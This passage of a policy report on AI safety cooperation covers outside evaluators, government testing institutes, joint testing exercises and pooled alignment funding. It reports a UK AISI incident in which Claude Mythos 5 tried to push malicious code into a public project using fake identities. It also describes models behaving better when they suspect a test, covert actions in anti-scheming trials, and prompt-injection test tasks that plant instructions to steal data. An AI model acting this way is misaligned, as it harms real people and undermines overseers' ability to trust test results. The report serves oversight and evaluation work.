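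Findings are much harder to transfer between companies. Suppose METR discovers that one company's monitoring system overlooks a certain type of agent. It can't warn a second company, because the flaw is confidential. It could check the second company's system for similar gaps, but only if its contracts allow it to use what it learned and the right person knows about the flaw. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, so a METR colleague working at the second company may never hear of the flaw. OpenAI's rules for its pilots also include cooling-off periods, which could slow how quickly people move between rivals.

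These restrictions are useful because companies wouldn't open their internal models to someone who might tell a competitor about them. But they also block much of what a merger would achieve. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence so that it would not help other developers. In a merged project, there would be no other developers to withhold it from. The companies could agree to let evaluators share information about safety flaws, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, after removing the commercial details. An evaluator who understands both systems would be a good judge of which details to remove.

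If several companies use the same evaluator, whatever it misses at one it will probably miss at the others, as with a shared test. OpenAI's use of four organisations with different methods is better in this respect, though each sees less than METR does at Anthropic.

### What the tests have changed

Some evidence suggests that outside tests lead companies to improve their safeguards. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses METR identified that affect its working safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

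Reviews have also changed what companies tell the public. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR a revised version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) expected the public version to reflect the revisions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on the dangers of automated AI research, it found that the report did not support its own conclusion, and again expected a revision. A better argument about an existing model makes it harder for a company to rely on a weak argument for the next one, though it doesn't make the existing model safer.

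Evidence about training is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier work in which Apollo helped OpenAI stress-test training meant to prevent scheming. In tests the two organisations published in 2025, the training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the trained models often recognised that they were being tested, which may explain part of the drop. OpenAI also says that outside tests have informed its decisions about releasing models, but it is hard to know what it would have released without them. None of these cases shows an outside evaluator stopping a release that a company wanted.

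### How much of a merger's benefit this brings

Outside testing is most useful for finding flaws that a developer has overlooked, so it can lower the risk at each company without merging any of them, but it doesn't reduce the number of places where a dangerous system could arise. The share captured is currently probably well below the 48 percent in the example with a second tester, because the deepest access covers one company and Google and Meta have not announced anything similar.

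Outside evaluators add few staff. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI, both companies that spend billions of dollars every quarter. OpenAI helps by paying for the compute that Transluce uses, but a merged project could move hundreds of researchers to safety. Outside evaluators could also make security slightly worse, because each is one more person who might leak something, and one who knows several companies' secrets is an attractive target for spies. Having evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment reduces this risk.

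Evaluators could do more to reduce race pressure and help companies slow down together. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a company has paused a certain type of training without revealing what its AI systems can do. The race models suggest that this information can be dangerous for close rivals to have. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making promises about pace verifiable.

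METR's November report shows how hard it is to keep a company's progress hidden. Most of the key evidence was removed, but readers still learned that AI was significantly speeding up development at Anthropic, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The companies so far have no binding agreement on the pace of development for an evaluator to verify. If they made one, METR could report a breach at Anthropic, but its team at OpenAI might see only the training run that OpenAI chose to show it.

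## The international network of government AI institutes

A national AI safety or security institute is a government body whose technical experts test advanced AI models and study their risks. Ten such bodies, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, work together on testing methods through an international network. Like METR and other private evaluators, most of them depend on companies for access to unreleased models. But the institutes have access to national security information that private evaluators lack. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* gives this as a reason for governments to test models.

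### What an institute does and how it gets access

The UK and the US announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that all three did research, developed standards and worked with other governments and with industry. Their work centred on testing, and none had regulatory powers. The UK had committed about £100 million to its institute until 2030 and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

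The British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

Government testing of frontier models began as a voluntary arrangement at the UK's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where a group of governments agreed with leading companies to build up public-sector capacity for testing. Out-Law News lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among the signatories. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but isn't on that list.

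Three of the network's members now work under quite different rules:

| Institute | How it gets access to models | What it can do if a model fails a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Voluntary cooperation by developers | Advise the developer and the government, and publish its findings |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Advise the developer and other parts of the US government |
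| EU AI Office | Voluntary cooperation, backed by a legal right to demand access | Support an order to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to such a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk, and take the model off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3 percent would be about $1.2 billion, slightly more than the fine needed in the earlier example to deter a company from releasing a model before testing is complete. However, the Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before release, and a model withdrawn in Europe could stay on sale everywhere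 else.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

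The American government can evidently stop a model, even though its testing institute can't. But outsiders can't tell how a test result might lead to such a decision. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), officials were still keeping the framework's details secret early that month.

### How the network lost the word "safety"

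The network grew out of a statement that several governments signed at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, but none was on the member list that UK AISI gave in July 2026.

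The founders' *Mission Statement* for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes the network as a "forum" for reaching a common technical understanding of AI risks and ways to reduce them. It gives the network no power over its members or companies.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government explained in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade news service MLex highlighted the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

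The network may have dropped "safety" from its name for political reasons. The British and American institutes had already done so, and keeping the word might have made it harder to keep the US as a member. NIST (2026) stated that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. The new name may also describe the work better. Five months before the change, the members declared that their largest joint exercise was more about testing methods than about how safe the models were. Both explanations could be true, and the second suggests that the renaming changed less than critics might fear.

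### Three joint testing exercises

If two institutes test the same model and get different results, a developer can quote whichever it prefers. The network has run three exercises to learn why results differ.

The network's first joint testing exercise accompanied the San Francisco meeting in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts that a source text did not contain. The second exercise accompanied the Paris summit in February 2025. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and the aim was to learn whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, covering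 five kinds of harm. The main lesson of these early exercises, quoted in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

The third and largest exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which plan and use software tools instead of only answering questions. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

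To test for fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were innocent, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group tested for carelessness. For example, an agent might have to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password, and it passed if it left that tweet out or asked the user what to do.

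Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the larger, closed model passed an average of 46 percent of the tasks, with a range of 33 to 57 percent across languages. The smaller open-weight model averaged 23 percent, with a range of 14 to 35 percent. Only the larger model was safer in English than in most other languages. In the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best combination of model and risk reached about 99 percent.

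An agent could fail a task by doing something dangerous, but also by refusing an innocent request or being unable to work its tools, so these low pass rates don't mean that the agents acted dangerously in most tasks. In English, about 30 percent of innocent tasks ended in technical failure. A later model could therefore score higher just by using its tools better, even if it were equally willing to commit fraud. Each figure also comes from a single run, in which a difference of 2 percentage points amounts to three tasks.

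Two other AI models judged the same behaviour, because governments can't afford to have people read every transcript. One disagreed with the human markers on about 23 percent of tasks and the other on about 28 percent. They were too lenient in most languages. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and both judges classified the request as innocent. The human markers sometimes disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

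### How far the measurements agreed

The fraud tests can't show whether nine institutes working separately would have reached the same pass rates, because Singapore ran all the main tests. The others translated the tasks, marked the results or tried variations. For example, France tested a different prompt for the judges, and South Korea tested models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer.

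The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests on two open-weight models, called E and F, using two sets of hacking challenges. Cybench had 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode had 79 easier ones. The three institutes began with the same settings and ten attempts at each task, then changed one setting at a time.

Most of these changes made no significant difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had little effect, and doubling the amount of text it could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no additional successes. The choice of challenges mattered most. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models, but the network's accounts differ on which. Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse at high temperatures, while UK AISI's summary of the same experiment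 names Model F. The full report is more likely to be right because it plots the success rates.

The models' inconsistency is a bigger problem for anyone comparing results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will usually report that the model can't do it. An institute that allows ten attempts and requires only one success has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of reporting that it can. Both would have measured the model correctly, but a government that wanted to ban any model able to do this task would probably reach opposite decisions depending on which result it used.

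Faults in the test can also hide an ability. Between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed involved a bug in the virtual machine, the simulated computer on which the agent worked. A more capable model might have worked around the bug, so a low score could have reflected flaws in the test as much as the model's limits.

### The practices that members agreed

Since the San Diego meeting, the network's members have been writing guidance based on lessons from their first three joint exercises, and they have apparently not published a fourth. NIST described a "preliminary consensus" at that meeting and said it reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guidance on automated tests. UK AISI also reported growing agreement on core principles, but listed several open questions, such as how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

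The members completed their first best-practice document in July 2026, when they met in Seoul. NAAIMES (2026), as the network abbreviates its name, wrote it mainly for third-party evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes four kinds of advice:

1. Evaluators should define what they want to learn before they choose a benchmark.
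2. They should make results comparable by paying attention to the model's settings and to the rules for scoring.
3. They should keep improving the instructions and tools they give a model until they see what it can really do, a process known as capability elicitation.
4. They should keep proper logs and check for bugs.

The second and fourth points address problems with repeated attempts and faulty machines. The third matters most for catastrophic risk, because an evaluator who gives up too early will declare a dangerous model harmless.

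The guidance covers automated tests of language models. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that another model often scores these tests. The third exercise found that such models could not reliably replace human judges when the model under test was an agent. The members have so far agreed on how to test systems that are easier to test than agents, although the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved agents. They plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

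Individual institutes have published advice on some of the open questions. The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about their methods but withhold data that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. The French institute suggests that evaluators with little time or money first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. That standard is hard for the network to meet because it can't make the decision itself.

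### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In late July 2026, UK AISI compared seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated computer networks. As a trusted partner of the developers, it could switch off the filters that normally block misuse. It also gave the agents internet access to measure their full ability.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing the actions on 28 July and published its report a week later.

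The institute also admitted that it had misconfigured some of the tasks, so that they appeared to the agent to have no legitimate solution, and that nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. State-run testing can therefore create dangers itself. The institute has since promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and better checks that its tasks are solvable.

Anthropic responded by examining the records itself. It confirmed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published on 23 October 2026, that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that these actions had affected real people and organisations. UK AISI published a separate investigation the same day, so readers could compare the developer's account with an outsider's.

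For that investigation, the institute's researchers replayed the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were not real. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

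UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less but mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The answer matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass the test and remain dangerous.

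This case shows how useful a state tester can be. UK AISI compared rival companies' models under the same conditions, found a danger that was not specific to one company, and published criticism that the developer took seriously. But Anthropic chose to cooperate. If it had disputed the findings and refused to investigate, UK AISI could have done little more than publish them and alert ministers.

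### Whether the institutes need more authority

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for tighter control of frontier models. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks for mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

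The signatories included four network members, Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. But the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), so the countries that host nearly all frontier developers were missing. The leaders also directed their demand for mandatory testing at companies and did not say which authority would enforce it.

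The UK, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US government, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and recognise that the network can help make results comparable (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The developers also commit to being able to shut down models under their control, even during training, but they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

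The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises UK AISI in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee identifies ten gaps, including the lack of a legal right to examine models, of mandatory incident reporting, and of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

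There are good reasons to hesitate before letting UK AISI block models. The institute was able to switch off the filters on Mythos 5 because Anthropic trusted it, and a company may be less open with a tester that can block its product. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" between keeping Britain in touch with the leading AI powers and answering louder calls for regulation. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the US and China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British ban could keep a model from British customers but could not prevent its training or release elsewhere.

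The measurements may not be reliable enough either. If a regulator halted a release because of one test, it would face a lawsuit in which the developer's experts could point to the number of attempts, the temperature and the faulty virtual machines. It is also unclear whether new powers would have helped in 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the British AI minister, told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. This argument is weaker than it seems, because nobody was required to follow those practices and the organisations involved, including the government's own institute, had not followed them.

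The trust objection doesn't rule out every kind of authority. Parliament could give UK AISI a legal right to test models before release and leave the decision to halt a release to a minister or a separate regulator. The institute could then remain a technical adviser, although companies would still know that its advice might lead to a halt. Araujo and colleagues reported concerns in 2024 that the institutes' closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. A legal right of access would make them less dependent on companies' goodwill.

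### What the network contributes without a merger

The network produces common methods, which would be needed to stop dangerous releases fairly and consistently, but it can't stop a release itself. In the earlier example of a second tester, developers captured 48 percent of the benefit of merging only because they fixed everything the tester found. If their fixes removed only half as much risk, the share would fall to 24 percent. A power to block release until they fixed the rest could recover the difference.

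The same gap limits the effect on race pressure. In the 2013 race model, a minimum safety level greatly reduced the risk because every team had to obey it. An agreed test stops a company from looking for the most lenient tester, but only if somebody requires the company to be tested. The network also doesn't change the number of places where a dangerous system could arise.

The network does better at spreading safety findings. Anyone can read its guidance, including xAI and Chinese developers, who are outside the Frontier Model Forum. But the findings are mostly about how to measure danger, not how to train a safer model. In the third exercise, the institutes also withheld the names of the models they tested, which made it easier to discuss methods frankly but meant customers couldn't use the results to choose a safer product.

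Institutes could improve security by using their governments' intelligence to warn developers about spies and attackers. But institutes with access to unreleased models could also leak secrets, as private evaluators could. The network has no joint programme for protecting model weights.

The network could be most useful in helping developers and countries slow down together. Governments can't agree to pause at a certain level of capability unless they can agree when a model has reached it. The capability thresholds in the September statement would require the comparable measurements that the network is trying to develop. But a pause would be hard to sustain if China might ignore it, and although China now has an institute, it isn't a member of the network. The existing tests also rely on models that developers choose to hand over, so they can't detect a secret training run.

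Cooperation between institutes avoids some duplicated work, since no single country could easily have found experts to translate and mark the fraud tests in nine languages. But it moves few people or machines from building AI to making it safe. The institutes can contribute more by funding research outside government, as UK AISI does through the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with several partners.

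## Jointly funded safety research and the question of what is safe to share

The Alignment Project is a fund in which governments, companies and foundations pool money for research on aligning AI. UK AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

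Public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia contribute to the Project, along with philanthropic backers such as Schmidt Sciences. The corporate funders are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* does not list Google, Meta or xAI as funders, although a Google DeepMind scientist sits on the Project's advisory board.

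At the launch, the technology news site DIGIT reported that the Project would also offer researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* named Amazon and Anthropic as the suppliers.

Universities, non-profits and companies could apply. They first sent a short proposal, which UK AISI assessed for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. More than 800 proposals came in from 42 countries, and UK AISI shortlisted 101. It intended each shortlisted team to spend four weeks improving its plan with an expert sponsor who would not sit on the judging panel. Sixty projects won funding, an average of £450,000 each.

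UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows each funder to score proposals by its own criteria, which could let a company favour research that suits its products. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection. That is plausible because OpenAI joined late and paid for more of the projects that experts had already vetted.

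### What the money has bought

Every project has to address one of two questions from UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to build one that doesn't try to. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is working on the second. In its design, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone.

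The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how the rules and incentives around an AI system affect its behaviour. They are also studying what a system should remember, since its developers can make it forget things, which an employer can't do with staff.

Few results have appeared so far. The Project and the foundation Coefficient Giving funded *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026. Midtraining is a stage between a model's broad first training and its final tuning, and developers can use it to teach the model how it ought to behave. OpenAI had published research on alignment midtraining in March, so an outside team was examining a method that a frontier developer was already studying.

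The Alignment Project is about three times the size of the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum manages, but it is tiny next to a developer's budget. OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). TechSpot puts the figure at $19.18 billion, up from $7.81 billion the year before. The Project's total funding of about $36 million would cover about 16.5 hours of that spending, and OpenAI's contribution to it would cover less than 3.5 hours. This comparison excludes OpenAI's internal alignment research.

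### Why developers underfund shared research

A published safety finding is what economists call a public good. Any number of developers can use it at once, and whoever paid for it can't stop others from using it. Suppose a research programme costs $30 million and would save each of five developers $10 million in expected losses from accidents. Together they would save $50 million, so the programme is worth funding, but no single developer would pay $30 million to save $10 million.

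If all five split the cost through a common fund, each pays $6 million and comes out $4 million ahead. But a developer does even better by staying out if the other four go ahead. They pay $7.5 million each, and the fifth saves its $10 million without paying anything. If every developer waits for the others to pay, the research doesn't get done.

The shortfall in safety funding grows with the number of developers. Suppose each doubling of safety research is worth the same fixed amount to every developer. A developer deciding alone stops paying when another dollar of research would save it less than a dollar. Five developers deciding together count the savings of all five, so they would fund five times as much research as one would alone.

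The public gains too, which is the main reason for governments and foundations to contribute. If the programme in the example also spared everyone else $100 million in harm, it would be worth $150 million, but the developers still wouldn't pay more than $50 million for it.

The Alignment Project makes it easy to share the cost of safety research, and its partners need only one team of reviewers. But joining is voluntary, so Google, Meta and xAI can use every published result without having helped fund it. Companies could reduce this problem by pledging money on condition that their rivals match it, because a rival that didn't contribute would then have less research to use.

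A single rich donor can also solve the problem, and can do so faster. Researchers from the non-profit Timaeus and from the UK AISI team that ran the Project have founded Resolution, a non-profit for alignment theory and experiments. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the foundation confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution's founders. The Project announced its first awards almost seven months after its launch. Resolution's grant is more than four times the size of the whole Project, although $52 million of it depends on hiring and on how much compute the work needs.

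A single donor also funds research according to one view of what is promising, whereas the Project's 60 teams range from cryptographers to cognitive scientists. OpenAI supports this variety, arguing that today's main alignment methods may stop working as models improve. Variety matters most if good AI systems are needed to contain a bad one.

The Project may not last, however. The British government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Alignment research takes years, and a team that can't count on a second grant may avoid the harder questions.

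### The Singapore Consensus

Funders in different countries can avoid duplicating work if they agree on what matters most. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an attempt at such an agreement. After a first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025, Singapore convened scientists for a second in May 2026, and the new text appeared in July. Three lead writers worked under a steering committee that included Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum.

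More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to this agenda. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which are outside the Forum and the planned Standards Authority. But the agenda is a list of research priorities with no budget, and it doesn't commit the contributors' employers to do the research or use the results.

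The contributors hold that companies and countries often have a mutual interest in research on managing AI's risks, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. They think that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often does little harm to anyone's competitive position. They single out the misuse of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once a developer releases such a model, nobody can recall it from another country, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the most durable safeguard, so the contributors want developers to share filters for content that would help someone make a weapon.

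The 2025 text covered three kinds of work: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 version adds societal resilience, which means preparing for failures and misuse that the other work does not prevent, for example by patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The contributors added it because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

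They also give more attention to models that can tell when someone is testing them, and to developers who use AI to supervise other AI, since people may struggle to check that supervision. A new companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

### Which research rivals can share

The Consensus doesn't assess whether each of its priorities is safe to share with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already made this assessment for four broad areas. The two texts are not independent, because Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both and the Consensus cites the earlier paper when discussing mutual interest.

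Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint work. It could make the world's most advanced AI more capable, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other strategic technology, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Confirming a claim about how a developer trained a model | Inspectors may see other secrets, or a partner may rig the tool | Easier |
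| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries may bend a standard to their own advantage | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and research software | A partner can use them to build dangerous systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help with a weapon or cyberattack | Good tests may draw on national security secrets | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against working together on the two harder areas, and they didn't try to measure the benefits of any of the four areas. The four don't include new ways of training an aligned model, which the Alignment Project funds.

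Verification is easier to share because an inspector only has to check a claim that a country has already made. Suppose the United States and China promise to keep a collection of virology papers out of their developers' training data. Their scientists could jointly build a tool that checks whether a model was trained on them. Both sides already have the papers, and the tool wouldn't make anyone's AI more capable. Inspectors wouldn't need to find out what else is in the training data.

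The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner could still rig the virology tool to always pass its own models, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Many of the methods are also immature, so scientists would first have to make them work.

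Now suppose the two countries want to know whether an AI system could shut down an electricity grid. A realistic test requires detailed knowledge of how a real grid works and where its defences are weak. If American scientists put this into a joint test, they would give China a guide to attacking the American grid, and Chinese scientists would face the same problem. The two sides could test models on an invented grid instead, but then neither would learn how safe its own grid is. They could probably share advice, as the international network does, on how many attempts to allow a model and how to score them, while each runs its realistic tests privately.

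American and Chinese academics already share a good deal. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

### When safety research makes models more capable

Capability spillover happens when safety research also helps developers build more powerful models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. RLHF makes a model more likely to do what people want, but also makes the model a much better product. Geoffrey Irving, a founder of Resolution and a chief scientist of UK AISI, played an important early part in establishing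 the technique at OpenAI and DeepMind.

At least one of the Alignment Project's grants could have a similar effect. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are working on a training method with more predictable results, which might help developers steer a model towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the transformer, the design behind most language models, makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, any developer could use the change to build a stronger model for the same money. None of the five criteria for first-stage proposals covers this risk.

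Spillover can also come through sales. The Singapore Consensus points out that companies hesitate to adopt AI agents because they are unreliable and insecure, so safer agents would sell better. British ministers present this as a benefit of the Alignment Project. But a developer can spend the extra revenue on training its next model.

The argument for publishing anyway is that keeping a safety finding secret leaves every other developer more dangerous. In the running example, where a finding cuts a developer's risk from 5 to 3 percent, the overall risk is 14.1 percent if all five developers use it, but 21.0 percent if only one does. Secrecy becomes the better choice only if spillover adds more than about 1.6 percentage points to each developer's risk, which would cancel four-fifths of the gain.

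This sum leaves out the time researchers lose if the finding also lets everyone build dangerous systems a year earlier, since they then have a year less for the rest of their safety work. It also leaves out that, in some race models, developers tend to race harder when safety is easier to achieve.

The United States faced a simpler version of this choice in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off without permission, and engineers could explain the early locks without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. Some AI safety research is similar. For example, a tool that catches an agent stealing passwords makes other developers' agents less dangerous without making them much more capable.

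RLHF shows that spillover can be large, but it is one unusually successful technique, and Scher saw little direct use in products for most published safety research. Reviewers can therefore judge projects individually. Resolution plans to publish openly by default after checking for dual-use risks, and the Alignment Project could ask its grantees to do the same. Funders can also look for research that favours defence. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the lab's Tinker service and suggests testing whether training can improve a model's defensive hacking skills while barely improving its offensive ones.

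### Whether developers use the findings

Publishing a finding makes it available to every developer, but they may not use it. Resolution's founders, some of whom ran the Alignment Project, write that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build frontier AI. They had an interest in saying so because they were launching a large organisation to fix the problem, but the claim also reflects poorly on the kind of research some of them had been funding.

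Part of the difficulty is technical, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and outsiders can rarely test it on a frontier model. The bigger problem may be motivation. The Singapore Consensus notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and calls for stronger incentives to use them.

RLHF spread through the industry because it made products better as well as safer. Developers don't have that incentive to adopt a technique that makes a model safer but also slower or less helpful. So the research that is safest to share, because it has the least capability spillover, may also be the research that developers are least likely to adopt. A fund that screens out spillover needs another way to get developers to use its findings.

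Suppose the Project produces the finding in the running example, but the only frontier developers to adopt it are OpenAI and Anthropic, which help fund the Project. The overall risk falls from 22.6 to 19.3 percent, which captures about 19 percent of a merger's benefit instead of 48 percent. Even this is optimistic, because neither company has publicly promised to try the results on its own models. Such a promise would cost them little compared with what they spend on research. The planned Standards Authority could also require its members to use a method once it had been shown to work, and that requirement would apply to Google too.

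Joint funding does little for most of the other benefits. It doesn't reduce the number of places where a dangerous system could arise, make model weights harder to steal, or ease companies' fear of losing customers. It could help developers slow down together if the research produced reliable ways to verify a pause, or strong evidence that one was necessary. Resolution's founders say they chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that they could speak out if they found only obstacles to alignment.

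The Project's clearest contribution is to bring more people into safety research, including mathematicians and economists who might never have worked for an AI company. It has done less to give them compute. If all 60 projects shared the £5 million in cloud credits equally, each would get about £83,000, enough for many experiments on small models but far too little to train a model close to the frontier.

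## Public computing power for safety researchers

Several governments give researchers time on AI computers that few universities could afford to buy. Safety researchers can apply alongside biologists and physicists, and the largest awards are worth far more than the £83,000 or so in cloud credits available to each Alignment Project team. The awards help less with experiments that need things only an AI company can provide.

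### What machine time can't replace

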